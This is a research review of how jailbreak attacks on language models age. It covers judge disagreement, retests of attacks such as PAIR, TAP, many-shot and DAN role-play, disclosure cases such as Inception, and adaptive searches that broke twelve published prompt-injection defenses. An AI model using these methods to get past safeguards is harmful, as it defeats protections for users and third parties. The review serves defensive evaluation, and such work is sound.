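A jailbreak's measured success rate can fall because the judge changed. *JailMeter* compared eight existing judging methods on 330 answers, none of which contained a stock refusal phrase. Human annotators counted 73 of the answers as real successes. The method from *JailbreakRadar* counted 305, and two other methods identified none of the 73. *JailbreakRadar* had reported that its judge matched human labels on 95% of 640 answers, but it drew those answers at random, so the sample presumably included many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also used GPT-4 as the judge, while *JailMeter* used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

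A more capable judge model can be worse at recognizing successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT is a widely used set of instructions that asks a judge whether an answer is specific and convincing. In *JailMeter*'s test, it caught 26% of the real successes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and none with GPT-5.1. A team that retested an old attack and switched to a newer judge at the same time could therefore record a success rate of zero for an attack that still worked as well as before.

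Old attacks are also partly tailored to the models researchers used to develop them. *JailMeter*'s retest found lower success on newer Llama and GPT models, but when an attack method needed a target model, the team used Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini and then sent the resulting prompts to all 12 models. An attacker facing a new model would rerun the method against that model. The retest therefore came closer to measuring the decline of old prompts than that of the techniques behind them.

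In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested published attacks on eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. They also could not reproduce the original success rates for some of the attacks. They note that some of the attacks are several years old and that the models of the time may have been easier to break. An attack tuned to one model also often transfers badly to others, they add, and papers disagree about what counts as a success. Fang and colleagues did reproduce published rates, on average, by keeping the original model and mostly the original judge. That makes these explanations more plausible than luck in the original experiments.

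In the MLCommons test, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. An earlier release of the benchmark had found an increase of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the difference as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Among the three smallest models in the new release, the increase was still about 21 points. The consortium doesn't disclose which attacks it used, so that developers can't train against them. As a result, outsiders can't compare an attack's age with its success.

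The benchmark's judge is another source of doubt. Against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share as unsafe even if every answer were safe, and the reported figure under attack was only 18.7%. The judge must raise far fewer false alarms on typical answers than on the labeled ones, so its accuracy depends on the kind of answer. If newer models answer in a different style, the measured success rate can change even when the attack works as well as before.

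Some models resist an attack only because they can't follow it. Chu and colleagues found that translating questions into Zulu worked for 79% of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 4% to 18% on three small open-weight models. The small models understood Zulu poorly and gave useless answers. *JailMeter* likewise found that small models sometimes had lower attack success rates than large ones because they failed to follow complicated instructions.

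This makes retests across generations hard to interpret, because newer models are usually more capable as well as better defended. An encoding attack may fail on a weak model, succeed on a stronger one, and fail again once safety training covers that encoding. Depending on which models are compared, a retest could show the attack becoming more or less effective. In the MLCommons test, encoding attacks and similar text alterations drew unsafe answers between 12% and 15% of the time, hardly more than plain requests did. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognized the attacks or misunderstood them, or whether the judge misclassified the answers.

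### Fixed prompts and adaptive search

Rewriting the attack for each new model avoids stale prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did this for three Claude models and found Fable 5.1 less robust than its predecessor. Franco applied four published families of attack to 7,826 harmful requests. In three of the families, an attacker model without safety training wrote new prompts for each request. The fourth consisted of six fixed templates, such as ciphers, split-up requests and role-play.

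| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The PAIR runs covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so those two figures are less reliable than the rest.

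The fixed templates almost never work on these two models. In about 47,000 attempts on each, Franco got 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. PAIR and TAP, which first appeared in late 2023, still work on a meaningful share of requests. Their success rates are far below the 62% and 94% in the papers that Fang and colleagues reproduced, but the requests, judges and target models all differ, so comparing these numbers doesn't give a reliable rate of decline.

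In *Jailbreak Foundry*, TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1, an older model than any Franco tested. Claude's defenses may be weaker against TAP than GPT-5.1's. The results may also differ because Fang and colleagues kept the original paper's settings, while Franco used a recent attacker model. A technique that uses a second model to write its prompts improves when that model is replaced with a better one, even if the method stays the same.

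Franco also found an attack that regained force. One-shot persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Franco used a newer attacker model for the later tests. But a stronger attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, whereas the rate for child safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco considers the direction of the persuasion result solid but its exact size uncertain. So a developer can strengthen one defense and weaken another in the same release.

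Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. An empty reply still means the attack failed, but this protection lasts only as long as the developer is willing to leave so many prompts unanswered.

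The rule for counting successes changes which model is easiest to break, even when the answers are the same. If one of the study's five judge models is enough to declare a success, Opus 4.8 is the easiest of the three models to break, at 10.4% against 9.9% for Fable 5.1. Under the usual four-of-five rule, Fable 5.1 is the easiest. Fable 5 is the hardest to break under every rule.

### A new attack before and after disclosure

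In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) introduce an attack that uses jailbreak research as its cover story. They compare it with four older attacks: PAIR and three that rely on long prompts (many-shot jailbreaking, PANDAS and NINJA). After disclosing the new attack to developers, they tested the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. The four older attacks reportedly scored 0% on it, and the new one scored 36% to 38%.

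He and Li's results on earlier OpenAI models support only a small part of the apparent pattern, in which old attacks stop working and a new one loses half its force. The table gives the attacks' success rates on two standard sets of forbidden requests, AdvBench first and then HarmBench. GPT-4 judged the AdvBench responses, and a specialized classifier judged the HarmBench responses.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
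|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 2% / 65% | 0% / 30% |
| NINJA | 0% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| Many-shot | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PANDAS | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| New attack, unaided | 78% / 83% | 34% / 26% |
| New attack, with help from GPT-4o | same as unaided | 86% / 73% |

Three of the four older attacks barely worked on GPT-4o, so their success rates had little room to fall. Only PAIR's could have declined, and only on HarmBench, where it scored 65%. It scored 2% on the other set against the same model, so a retest using only that set would have missed the decline.

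Whether the new attack has weakened depends on which variant is the baseline. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the variant that gets part of its material from the older GPT-4o succeeded 73% to 86% of the time, so the later model's 36% to 38% is a fall of about half. The unaided variant succeeded only 26% to 34% of the time, so measured against that there is no fall. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 40 points, since five repeats of the aided attack on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a standard deviation of about 4 points. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding model from an earlier generation, so even a real drop could reflect OpenAI's general hardening as easily as its response to the disclosure.

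Most of this literature also has a conflict of interest. A paper that introduces an attack usually retests older ones, and its authors look better if the older ones fail. He and Li ran PAIR with three parallel searches of five rounds each, instead of the original 30 searches of three rounds, to keep costs similar. They report reaching the same conclusion with the original setting. Still, few researchers tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. *Jailbreak Foundry* and the MLCommons benchmark do not promote an attack of their own, so their low scores for old attacks are somewhat more trustworthy.

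He and Li also show why blocking known prompts may achieve little. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a short description of the attack's principles, and it built five separate working versions for about $3 each. On three leading commercial models, these versions succeeded 72% to 75% of the time on average. They worked about as often as the handmade attack on two of the models and less often on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer who patched the handmade prompts would still face the other versions. Success rates varied much more across the five versions than across repeats of the original, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, so one weak rebuild of an old attack is not enough to show that the attack no longer works.

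### The same attack on different developers' models

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying. Anthropic researchers described it publicly in 2024. When He and Li tested it on the leading models of three companies, it scored 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, between 36% and 54% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 64% and 71% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about a year and a half after the description, so even a company that discovers an attack evidently doesn't always fix it in that time.

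FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models, runs an AI Security Leaderboard that shows a similar split. Its testers reportedly combined public techniques and found many universal jailbreaks for two of the four models they tested, and none for the other two. The techniques were equally public for all four developers, so the age of the techniques can't explain the difference. The testers may have missed universal jailbreaks for the other two models. As Maple and colleagues note, the leaderboard also covers only weapons of mass harm, explosives and offensive hacking. Developers tend to focus their defenses on these topics, so the same two models might do worse on fraud or harassment.

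The success rate of fixed role-play prompts also varies widely between developers' models. In the MLCommons test, role-play and template attacks were the most successful category and drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average across eight open-weight models. Franco's fixed templates, which included role-play, worked less than 0.2% of the time on two Claude models. The two teams used different prompts and judges, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

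A single half-life for published jailbreaks would therefore average together developers who have blocked an attack and developers who have not. Attackers can choose which model to use, so for judging misuse risk, that average is less useful than the time taken by the slowest developer whose model is capable enough to do damage.

### Counting attempts instead of months

Topol (2026) applies survival analysis to repeated attempts at breaking a model. An analysis of this kind measures time in attempts, and a request "survives" until an attempt first obtains the forbidden output. The result shows how much effort an attack needs on a given day, but not how the attack's effectiveness changes over time.

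If every attempt has the same chance p of success, half the requests have been broken after

k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

attempts. For p = 1% that is about 69 attempts. A script that tries once a minute gets there in a little over an hour, and a person who tries ten times a day needs a week. The attack has the same "half-life" of 69 attempts in both cases, and the model may not have changed at all.

The assumption that the chance of success is constant is also usually wrong. In Franco's tree search, which ran for at most three steps, the first step produced 52% of the successes against Fable 5 and 54% of those against Fable 5.1. If every step had the same small chance of success, the first would have produced about a third. The difference is probably because the attack works almost immediately on some requests and fails on others however long the attacker tries. If so, extrapolating from the early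 attempts would make the attack look much stronger than it is.

To measure how an attack's effectiveness changes over time, researchers would have to plot the same curve for model snapshots from different dates. Suppose an attack breaks half the requests within 10 attempts in March but needs 200 in September. Its success rate after 1,000 attempts might be close to 100% in both months, so a retest that reported only that figure would show no decline, even though breaking half the requests took 20 times as many attempts. If the retest allowed only five attempts, the attack might appear to have almost stopped working by September, when it had only become slower. Davies's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, for two models released six months apart, is informative because it records both the effort and the dates.

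## Jailbreaks in circulation and after disclosure

Many jailbreaks never appear in a research paper. Users post them on forums, copy them and rewrite them when they stop working. Two studies used such posts to track jailbreaks through 2023. The models they tested are obsolete, but the studies cover thousands of prompts with known dates. A few later cases show what developers did after someone reported a jailbreak to them.

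### How long prompts stayed online

*Do Anything Now* draws on 15,140 prompts, dated from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. It counts 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly with one another, but this doesn't show how well their judgments matched the tags.

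Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. Jailbreaks also grew longer, with peaks in length in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. This suggests that users were rewriting prompts in response to patches, although longer prompts were not reliably more successful.

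Grouping the prompts by similar wording gave 131 families. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families averaged two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The authors suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, which is plausible. But part of the difference in duration arises because a family with more posts is more likely to include an early one and a late one.

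The study's best-known figure for durability, 240 days, measures how long a prompt was available online, not how long it kept working. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. The tests used model snapshots dated March 2023, so a prompt could exceed 95% in the test and still fail on the version of ChatGPT that people were using by the end of those 240 days.

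Discord users of one jailbreak family asked one another not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection by developers, evidently believing that publicity leads to patches. The family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, whereas the average lag between a first appearance on Reddit or Discord and the websites was 23 days. Comparing such half-secret prompts with openly shared ones would come close to the control group that the finance literature recommends. The study's reported results don't allow this comparison because they combine all the large families when measuring success on different snapshots.

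### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

The study tested whether the jailbreaks lasted by running prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, with questions from 13 forbidden categories. It used five prompts from each of the 11 large families and another 129 from the small ones.

| Snapshot, 2023 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
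|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the model often answered questions in some categories, such as political lobbying and financial advice, even without a jailbreak. The model answered plain questions as often in November as in March, so it had not become stricter in general, but its response to the jailbreaks had changed. By November, adding one to a question cut the chance of an answer from about 42% to 10%.

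The researchers then attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic. The November snapshot refused those too, so it must have been reacting to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the request. They infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. These refusals are much better evidence of a targeted patch than a falling success rate alone.

The oldest large family of jailbreaks, built around a role-play character called DAN (for "do anything now"), first appeared on January 8, 2023. The jailbreaks' average success rate had barely changed by the June snapshot, 156 days after that date, but had fallen sharply by the November one, 302 days after it. If DAN followed the average, it lasted roughly five to ten months. A half-life would be meaningless because the success rate fell in a step.

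Programs that used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API may have stayed exposed for longer. Chu and colleagues' retest showed that the default name "gpt-3.5-turbo" still pointed to the June snapshot until February 16, 2024, 102 days after the date of the November snapshot. So a model developer can have a more resistant model available for months while many customers still use the old one. Anyone measuring how quickly a jailbreak is patched has to decide whether to measure to the date the fix exists or the date it reaches users.

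The November safeguard was also shallow, because OpenAI had blocked the prompts without removing the technique behind them. Researchers automatically reworded the blocked jailbreaks by machine translation, paraphrasing or adding random typos. The most successful of these methods raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, and another raised the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, a reworded jailbreak still did slightly worse than a plain question. But an attacker needs only one good prompt, and rewording the best one usually beat its old score within four tries.

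Three prompts from the small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot, while none from the large families did. Developers may patch popular prompts and overlook the rest, but the evidence for this is thin. In March, 37 prompts from large families and 50 from small ones had exceeded 80%. If the three survivors were among those 50, and popularity made no difference, three prompts picked at random from the 87 would all come from small families nearly one time in five.

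The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which makes the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report. OpenAI could have found the same prompts on Reddit, so the November safeguard can't be attributed to the report.

### A year of attacks rebuilt from votes

A filter can also become less effective when nobody is trying to defeat it, because attackers move on to other prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly this happens. The measurement required knowing which jailbreaks people were using on each day of 2023, but chatbot companies keep their users' conversations private.

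They turned to JailbreakChat, a website where users posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. From 188 archived copies of the site, the authors recovered the votes for 76 jailbreaks between February and December 2023, filling the gaps between copies with straight lines. They then imagined two kinds of user. A novice picks a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes, and an experienced user picks one in proportion to the votes it is currently gaining. With equal numbers of each, the chance that someone uses jailbreak i on a given day is

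P(i) = ½ × v_i / Σv + ½ × g_i / Σg

where v_i is its net votes, g_i is its daily gain, and negative values count as zero. Suppose that one jailbreak has 900 votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine. Novices choose the first 90% of the time and experienced users choose it 10% of the time, so each jailbreak gets half of the day's use.

Ten draws a day produced about 3,000 simulated attacks. The authors added roughly 900 more from the *Do Anything Now* collection, after discarding about two thirds of the 2,674 entries they examined. Many of the discarded entries were stories written to extract a single piece of explicit content, or harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, so counts based on users' tags can overstate the number of jailbreaks. For ordinary traffic, they used 19,650 harmless requests from real chat logs.

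The even split between novices and experienced users is a guess. Each JailbreakChat prompt is also treated as first appearing on the day it received the most votes, which removes its earliest users from the record. The result is only a reasonable approximation of how the popularity of jailbreaks changes over time.

A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. How fast that decline seems depends heavily on whether one measures catches or misses. The share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, which implies a half-life of about nine and a half years. But the share missed grew more than 27-fold, doubling about every two months. An attacker picking jailbreaks at random would have needed about 500 tries on average to get one past the detector when it was new, and about 18 nine months later. The miss rate is the better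 guide to risk, since an attacker may need only one jailbreak to get through.

A jailbreak that gets past the detector doesn't always get a harmful answer. In fact, 43% of the retrained detector's misses had produced nothing harmful.

### What retraining restores

*JailbreaksOverTime* proposes retraining the detector every week on its own judgments. The detector labels the past week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the developer trains the next version as if those labels were correct. People label only the first month. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained. Having people label every message each week would have done no better.

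A detector that retrains itself can keep up with new jailbreaks with little human labeling, but it has to start out accurate, because otherwise it learns from its own mistakes. When people labeled only the first week of data, a detector that retrained itself every two months did no better than a fixed one. Both caught 95.5% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.3% of harmless requests. Human labels would have kept the detection rate at 99.6%.

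Its success also depends on jailbreaks changing slowly, and the data may exaggerate how slowly they change. According to *Do Anything Now*, JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, when it had 79. The 76 jailbreaks in the later study are probably almost the same set. If so, about three quarters of the attacks in the benchmark came from a list that hardly grew after the spring, and most of the later change came from people voting for different old prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes prompts appearing throughout the year, but it dates them by when people voted for them, not by when they were posted.

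Weekly retraining kept the detector current with new versions of familiar techniques but was close to useless against unfamiliar ones. AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the study's data, search for text that makes a model comply. Among attempts that drew harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of those made with AutoDAN and 14% of those made with GCG.

A second tool did better, catching 51% and 79% of the same attempts. It tests a suspected jailbreak's effect instead of its wording. When a message produces a harmful answer, the tool separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches it to ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a test model gives. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, so the paper suggests using it to alert human analysts. That would let a developer find a new jailbreak in its own traffic before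 anyone publishes or reports it.

All of this assumes that attackers don't design their prompts to get past the detector, so the 5.5% measures how fast a detector becomes less effective without deliberate evasion.

### Inception, "resolved" and apparently still working

"Inception" is a role-play jailbreak that nests one fictional scenario inside another. The researcher David Kuszmar reported it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists affected services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Almost the same wording worked on all the services.

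Kuszmar later wrote about his work in *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten News's summary of the article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, he said his exploits worked on nearly all major models, and he called for slower deployment. *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes his more recent complaint against the company.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
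| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI receive the report | CERT Coordination Center |
| March 18 | Meta receives it | CERT Coordination Center |
| March 27 | DeepSeek replies | CERT Coordination Center |
| April 8 | X receives it | CERT Coordination Center |
| April 25 | The notice appears, stating that vendors have altered their services | CERT Coordination Center |
| July 2026 | Kuszmar describes seven jailbreaks, two of which had worked on Claude | Kuszmar, via iGuRu.gr |
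| Date not given | Anthropic marks those two "resolved" | Kuszmar, via iGuRu.gr |
| November 2026 | The same Inception prompts work on Claude | Kuszmar, via iGuRu.gr |

The November test was a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, which Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, dates to around November 19. If Kuszmar is right, a jailbreak that Anthropic had known about for 20 months and that had been public for almost 19 still worked with its wording unchanged. He argues that even the most basic blocklist would have caught it, and reports that Anthropic did not reply to him.

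The 2025 notice is weaker evidence of a fix than it appears. It doesn't name the vendors that altered their services, and its list of responses includes a statement only from DeepSeek. The CERT Coordination Center marks DeepSeek "not affected", but in its statement DeepSeek accepts that the prompts are a jailbreak and disputes only that they reveal a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "unknown". Microsoft is missing from the list of responses, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

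Several things could explain what happened in November. Anthropic may have trained one version of Claude to resist the prompts and then replaced it with a version that didn't. It may have closed the report without changing anything. Or it may have made the prompts fail most of the time, and Kuszmar may have seen one of the times they still worked. His account, as iGuRu.gr reports it, doesn't give the version of Claude or a success rate. Running the same prompts many times on each dated snapshot since March 2025 would probably show which explanation is right, at least for the snapshots that Anthropic still makes available.

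Kuszmar's point about the blocklist is fair, but it concerns diligence more than safety. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that an attacker can get around a block on exact wording with a few automatic edits, so adding one would have protected Claude very little. The failure would show that nobody reran a known jailbreak before releasing a new model. Software companies routinely rerun tests for old bugs to catch such failures, and retrying a saved prompt takes almost no effort.

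The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and was more concerned that they worked on so many services. A developer with limited staff could reasonably fix other things first. That would justify leaving the report open, but not marking it "resolved".

### Claude Fable 5, patched in 18 days

Anthropic responded far more quickly to the Amazon researchers' attack on Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government placed it under export controls in response to the researchers' report, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users. Anthropic had its new classifier by the time the controls ended on June 30.

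The model returned 18 days after the order, and the engineering may have taken less time, since the date also depended on the government. This is a poor guide to how long a company would take to respond to an ordinary report, because Anthropic could not sell its newest model until it had dealt with the problem. Neither Anthropic nor any other company faced comparable pressure to deal with Inception.

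People disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who wrote that the requests were "not a guardrail bypass". As she saw it, they asked the model to find bugs in code, fix them and test the fixes, which defenders do every day. The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Willison agreed and feared that officials who didn't understand the technology would ban any model useful for security work. Anthropic took a position in between, calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

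The main dispute is whether a request can count as an attack when an honest user would write the same thing. If a model finds a flaw and writes a test that triggers it, the test helps a defender confirm the repair but could also help an attacker break into systems that haven't installed it. Moussouris considers this a legitimate use with some risk. Officials worried about misuse could call it a hole in the safeguards, because the attacker gets the same help whatever the request looks like. An industry scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks followed, but it can't prevent the same test from being useful to both defenders and attackers.

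The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, which partly supports Moussouris, since one would expect this if the technique resembles ordinary defensive work. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block many more harmless requests than attacks. If 100 of every million coding requests used the technique, a classifier that caught 99% of them and flagged 1% of the rest would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has not published the ones needed to calculate the real ratio, but almost any filter for rare attacks has some version of this problem.

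False alarms also make a patch less likely to last, because a company whose filter annoys enough programmers has a good reason to loosen it, as Anthropic did with its biology filters that August. Retesting the Amazon technique on June 30 would not show whether it works against the filter in use six months later.

### Seven months of warnings

Lior Rokach and Michael Fire of Ben-Gurion University reported a universal jailbreak to several leading chatbot companies, whose responses they described as "often inadequate". According to Tech.co, the findings had been online since late 2024, and many of the chatbots were still vulnerable seven months after the discovery. Futurism emphasized that the jailbreak still worked even though the industry had long known about this kind of attack.

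The jailbreak lasted at least seven months on every chatbot that was still vulnerable. The word "many" leaves the share of chatbots that failed unknown, and those that resisted may never have been vulnerable. Still, the case shows that publishing a universal jailbreak and telling the companies about it does not reliably get it fixed within half a year.

Inception and the Ben-Gurion jailbreak both worked on several companies' chatbots, which may have slowed the response. A company can expect the blame for a flaw that it knows to exist only in its own product. When the same prompt works on all its competitors' chatbots too, it has less to lose by waiting and can describe the jailbreak as a problem for the whole industry. None of the companies has confirmed that it reasoned this way, but Fable 5, the one case with a quick and documented patch, is also the one in which a single company faced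 all the consequences of delay.

### Which cases become public

It would be risky to conclude from these cases that developers usually ignore reports until a government intervenes, because people hear about only a small and unusual share of reports. Researchers have more to write about when their emails go unanswered for months than when a report leads to a fix within a week.

The resulting distortion can be large. In a hypothetical case, developers receive 100 reports, fix 80 of the jailbreaks within a month and leave 20 working after a year. If 5% of the researchers whose jailbreaks were fixed write about them, and 50% of the others do, the public will hear of four quick fixes and ten failures. Failures would then make up 71% of the published cases but 20% of all reported ones.

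There is also a bias in the other direction. Criminals who find a jailbreak have reason to keep it secret, as some Discord users did in 2023, and a jailbreak that no developer knows about can work for years without appearing in any records. Companies are also freer to announce their successes than their failures. Anthropic described one patch publicly in some detail because it had to explain why Fable 5 had disappeared and come back. It would have had no similar reason to announce that an old role-play prompt had started working again.

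Nobody knows which bias is larger, so even a long list of such cases would not show how long a fix typically takes. Working that out would require a complete log of reports, including unremarkable ones, with the date each arrived, the date of any fix and the results of later retests. Companies that run reporting programs could compile one from their own records. The CERT Coordination Center already publishes some of this information in its Inception notice, which gives the date each listed company received the report but not when any of them fixed the problem.

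## Published defenses tested by attackers who know them

Image classifiers went through this cycle before language models did. By 2014, researchers had found that slight changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defenses followed. Three studies then attacked those defenses with methods designed for each one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detection methods they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely broke six of nine defenses from a single conference and partly broke a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, although their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) quotes Carlini's later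 assessment that a decade of such research had made "limited progress".

Many designers of language-model defenses went back to easier tests, such as running a fixed list of old jailbreaks. In 2024, Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, had people attack some of these defenses over several messages. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests. The reported success rates of automated single-message attacks on the same defenses were below 10%.

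### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language-model defenses against adaptive attacks. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, while the other ten guard against prompt injection.

The simplest defenses add instructions. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO finds protective wording through optimization. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that inspect text for signs of an attack.

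Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text probably caused it, because the user's request was missing from the second run.

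Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best ones and uses them to improve the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based program uses the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help. The team found this unreliable and used it only on RPO.
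- In reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training writes the attacks, and the program adjusts that model's weights to favor whatever scores well. It made five attempts per session and ran 32 sessions for each sample.
- In evolutionary search, one model rewrites the most promising attempts from a growing pool and another grades the results from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
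- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the team picked the attackers it thought most likely to succeed. The best attack worked at least 90% of the time against 10 of the 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against PIGuard, the best attack worked 71% of the time. For Data Sentinel, the team instead measured whether the attacker could make the model do another task, and the attacker succeeded in every case.

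The original tests were misleading partly because the models behind the defenses already resisted the old attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, comes with a standard attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense. The evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of the same tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it. The search raised those rates to 100% and 99%, so Spotlighting gave that model almost no protection against either attack.

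Some defenses did reduce the success of adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome these defenses, which is plausible, but they did not test it. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

People beat every challenge in the competition. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

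The human competitors did not know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, and learned by watching the agent's responses. Keeping a design secret would therefore not have stopped them. The results for MELON show most clearly how much secrecy helps. Against an agent running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 100% of the time with no defense, 76% with MELON when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker had read the paper and the code. Knowledge of the design thus cut MELON's already small protection from 24 percentage points to five.

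### From publication to the first break

The table gives the publication date that Nasr and colleagues cite for each defense and the time until the first known published break. The success rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Published | First published break | Interval | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
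| Spotlighting | March 2024 | by October 2025 | 19 months | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | October 2024 | by October 2025 | 12 months | 95% |
| RPO | November 2024 | by October 2025 | 11 months | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | 2024 | 2024 | hours | 100% |
| StruQ | February 2024 | by October 2025 | 20 months | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | by October 2025 | 3 months | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | 2024 | by October 2025 | 10 to 21 months | 90% |
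| PromptGuard 2 | April 2025 | by October 2025 | 6 months | 94% |
| PIGuard | July 2025 | by October 2025 | 3 months | 71% |
| Model Armor | 2025 | by October 2025 | unclear | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | May 2025 | by October 2025 | 5 months | all cases |
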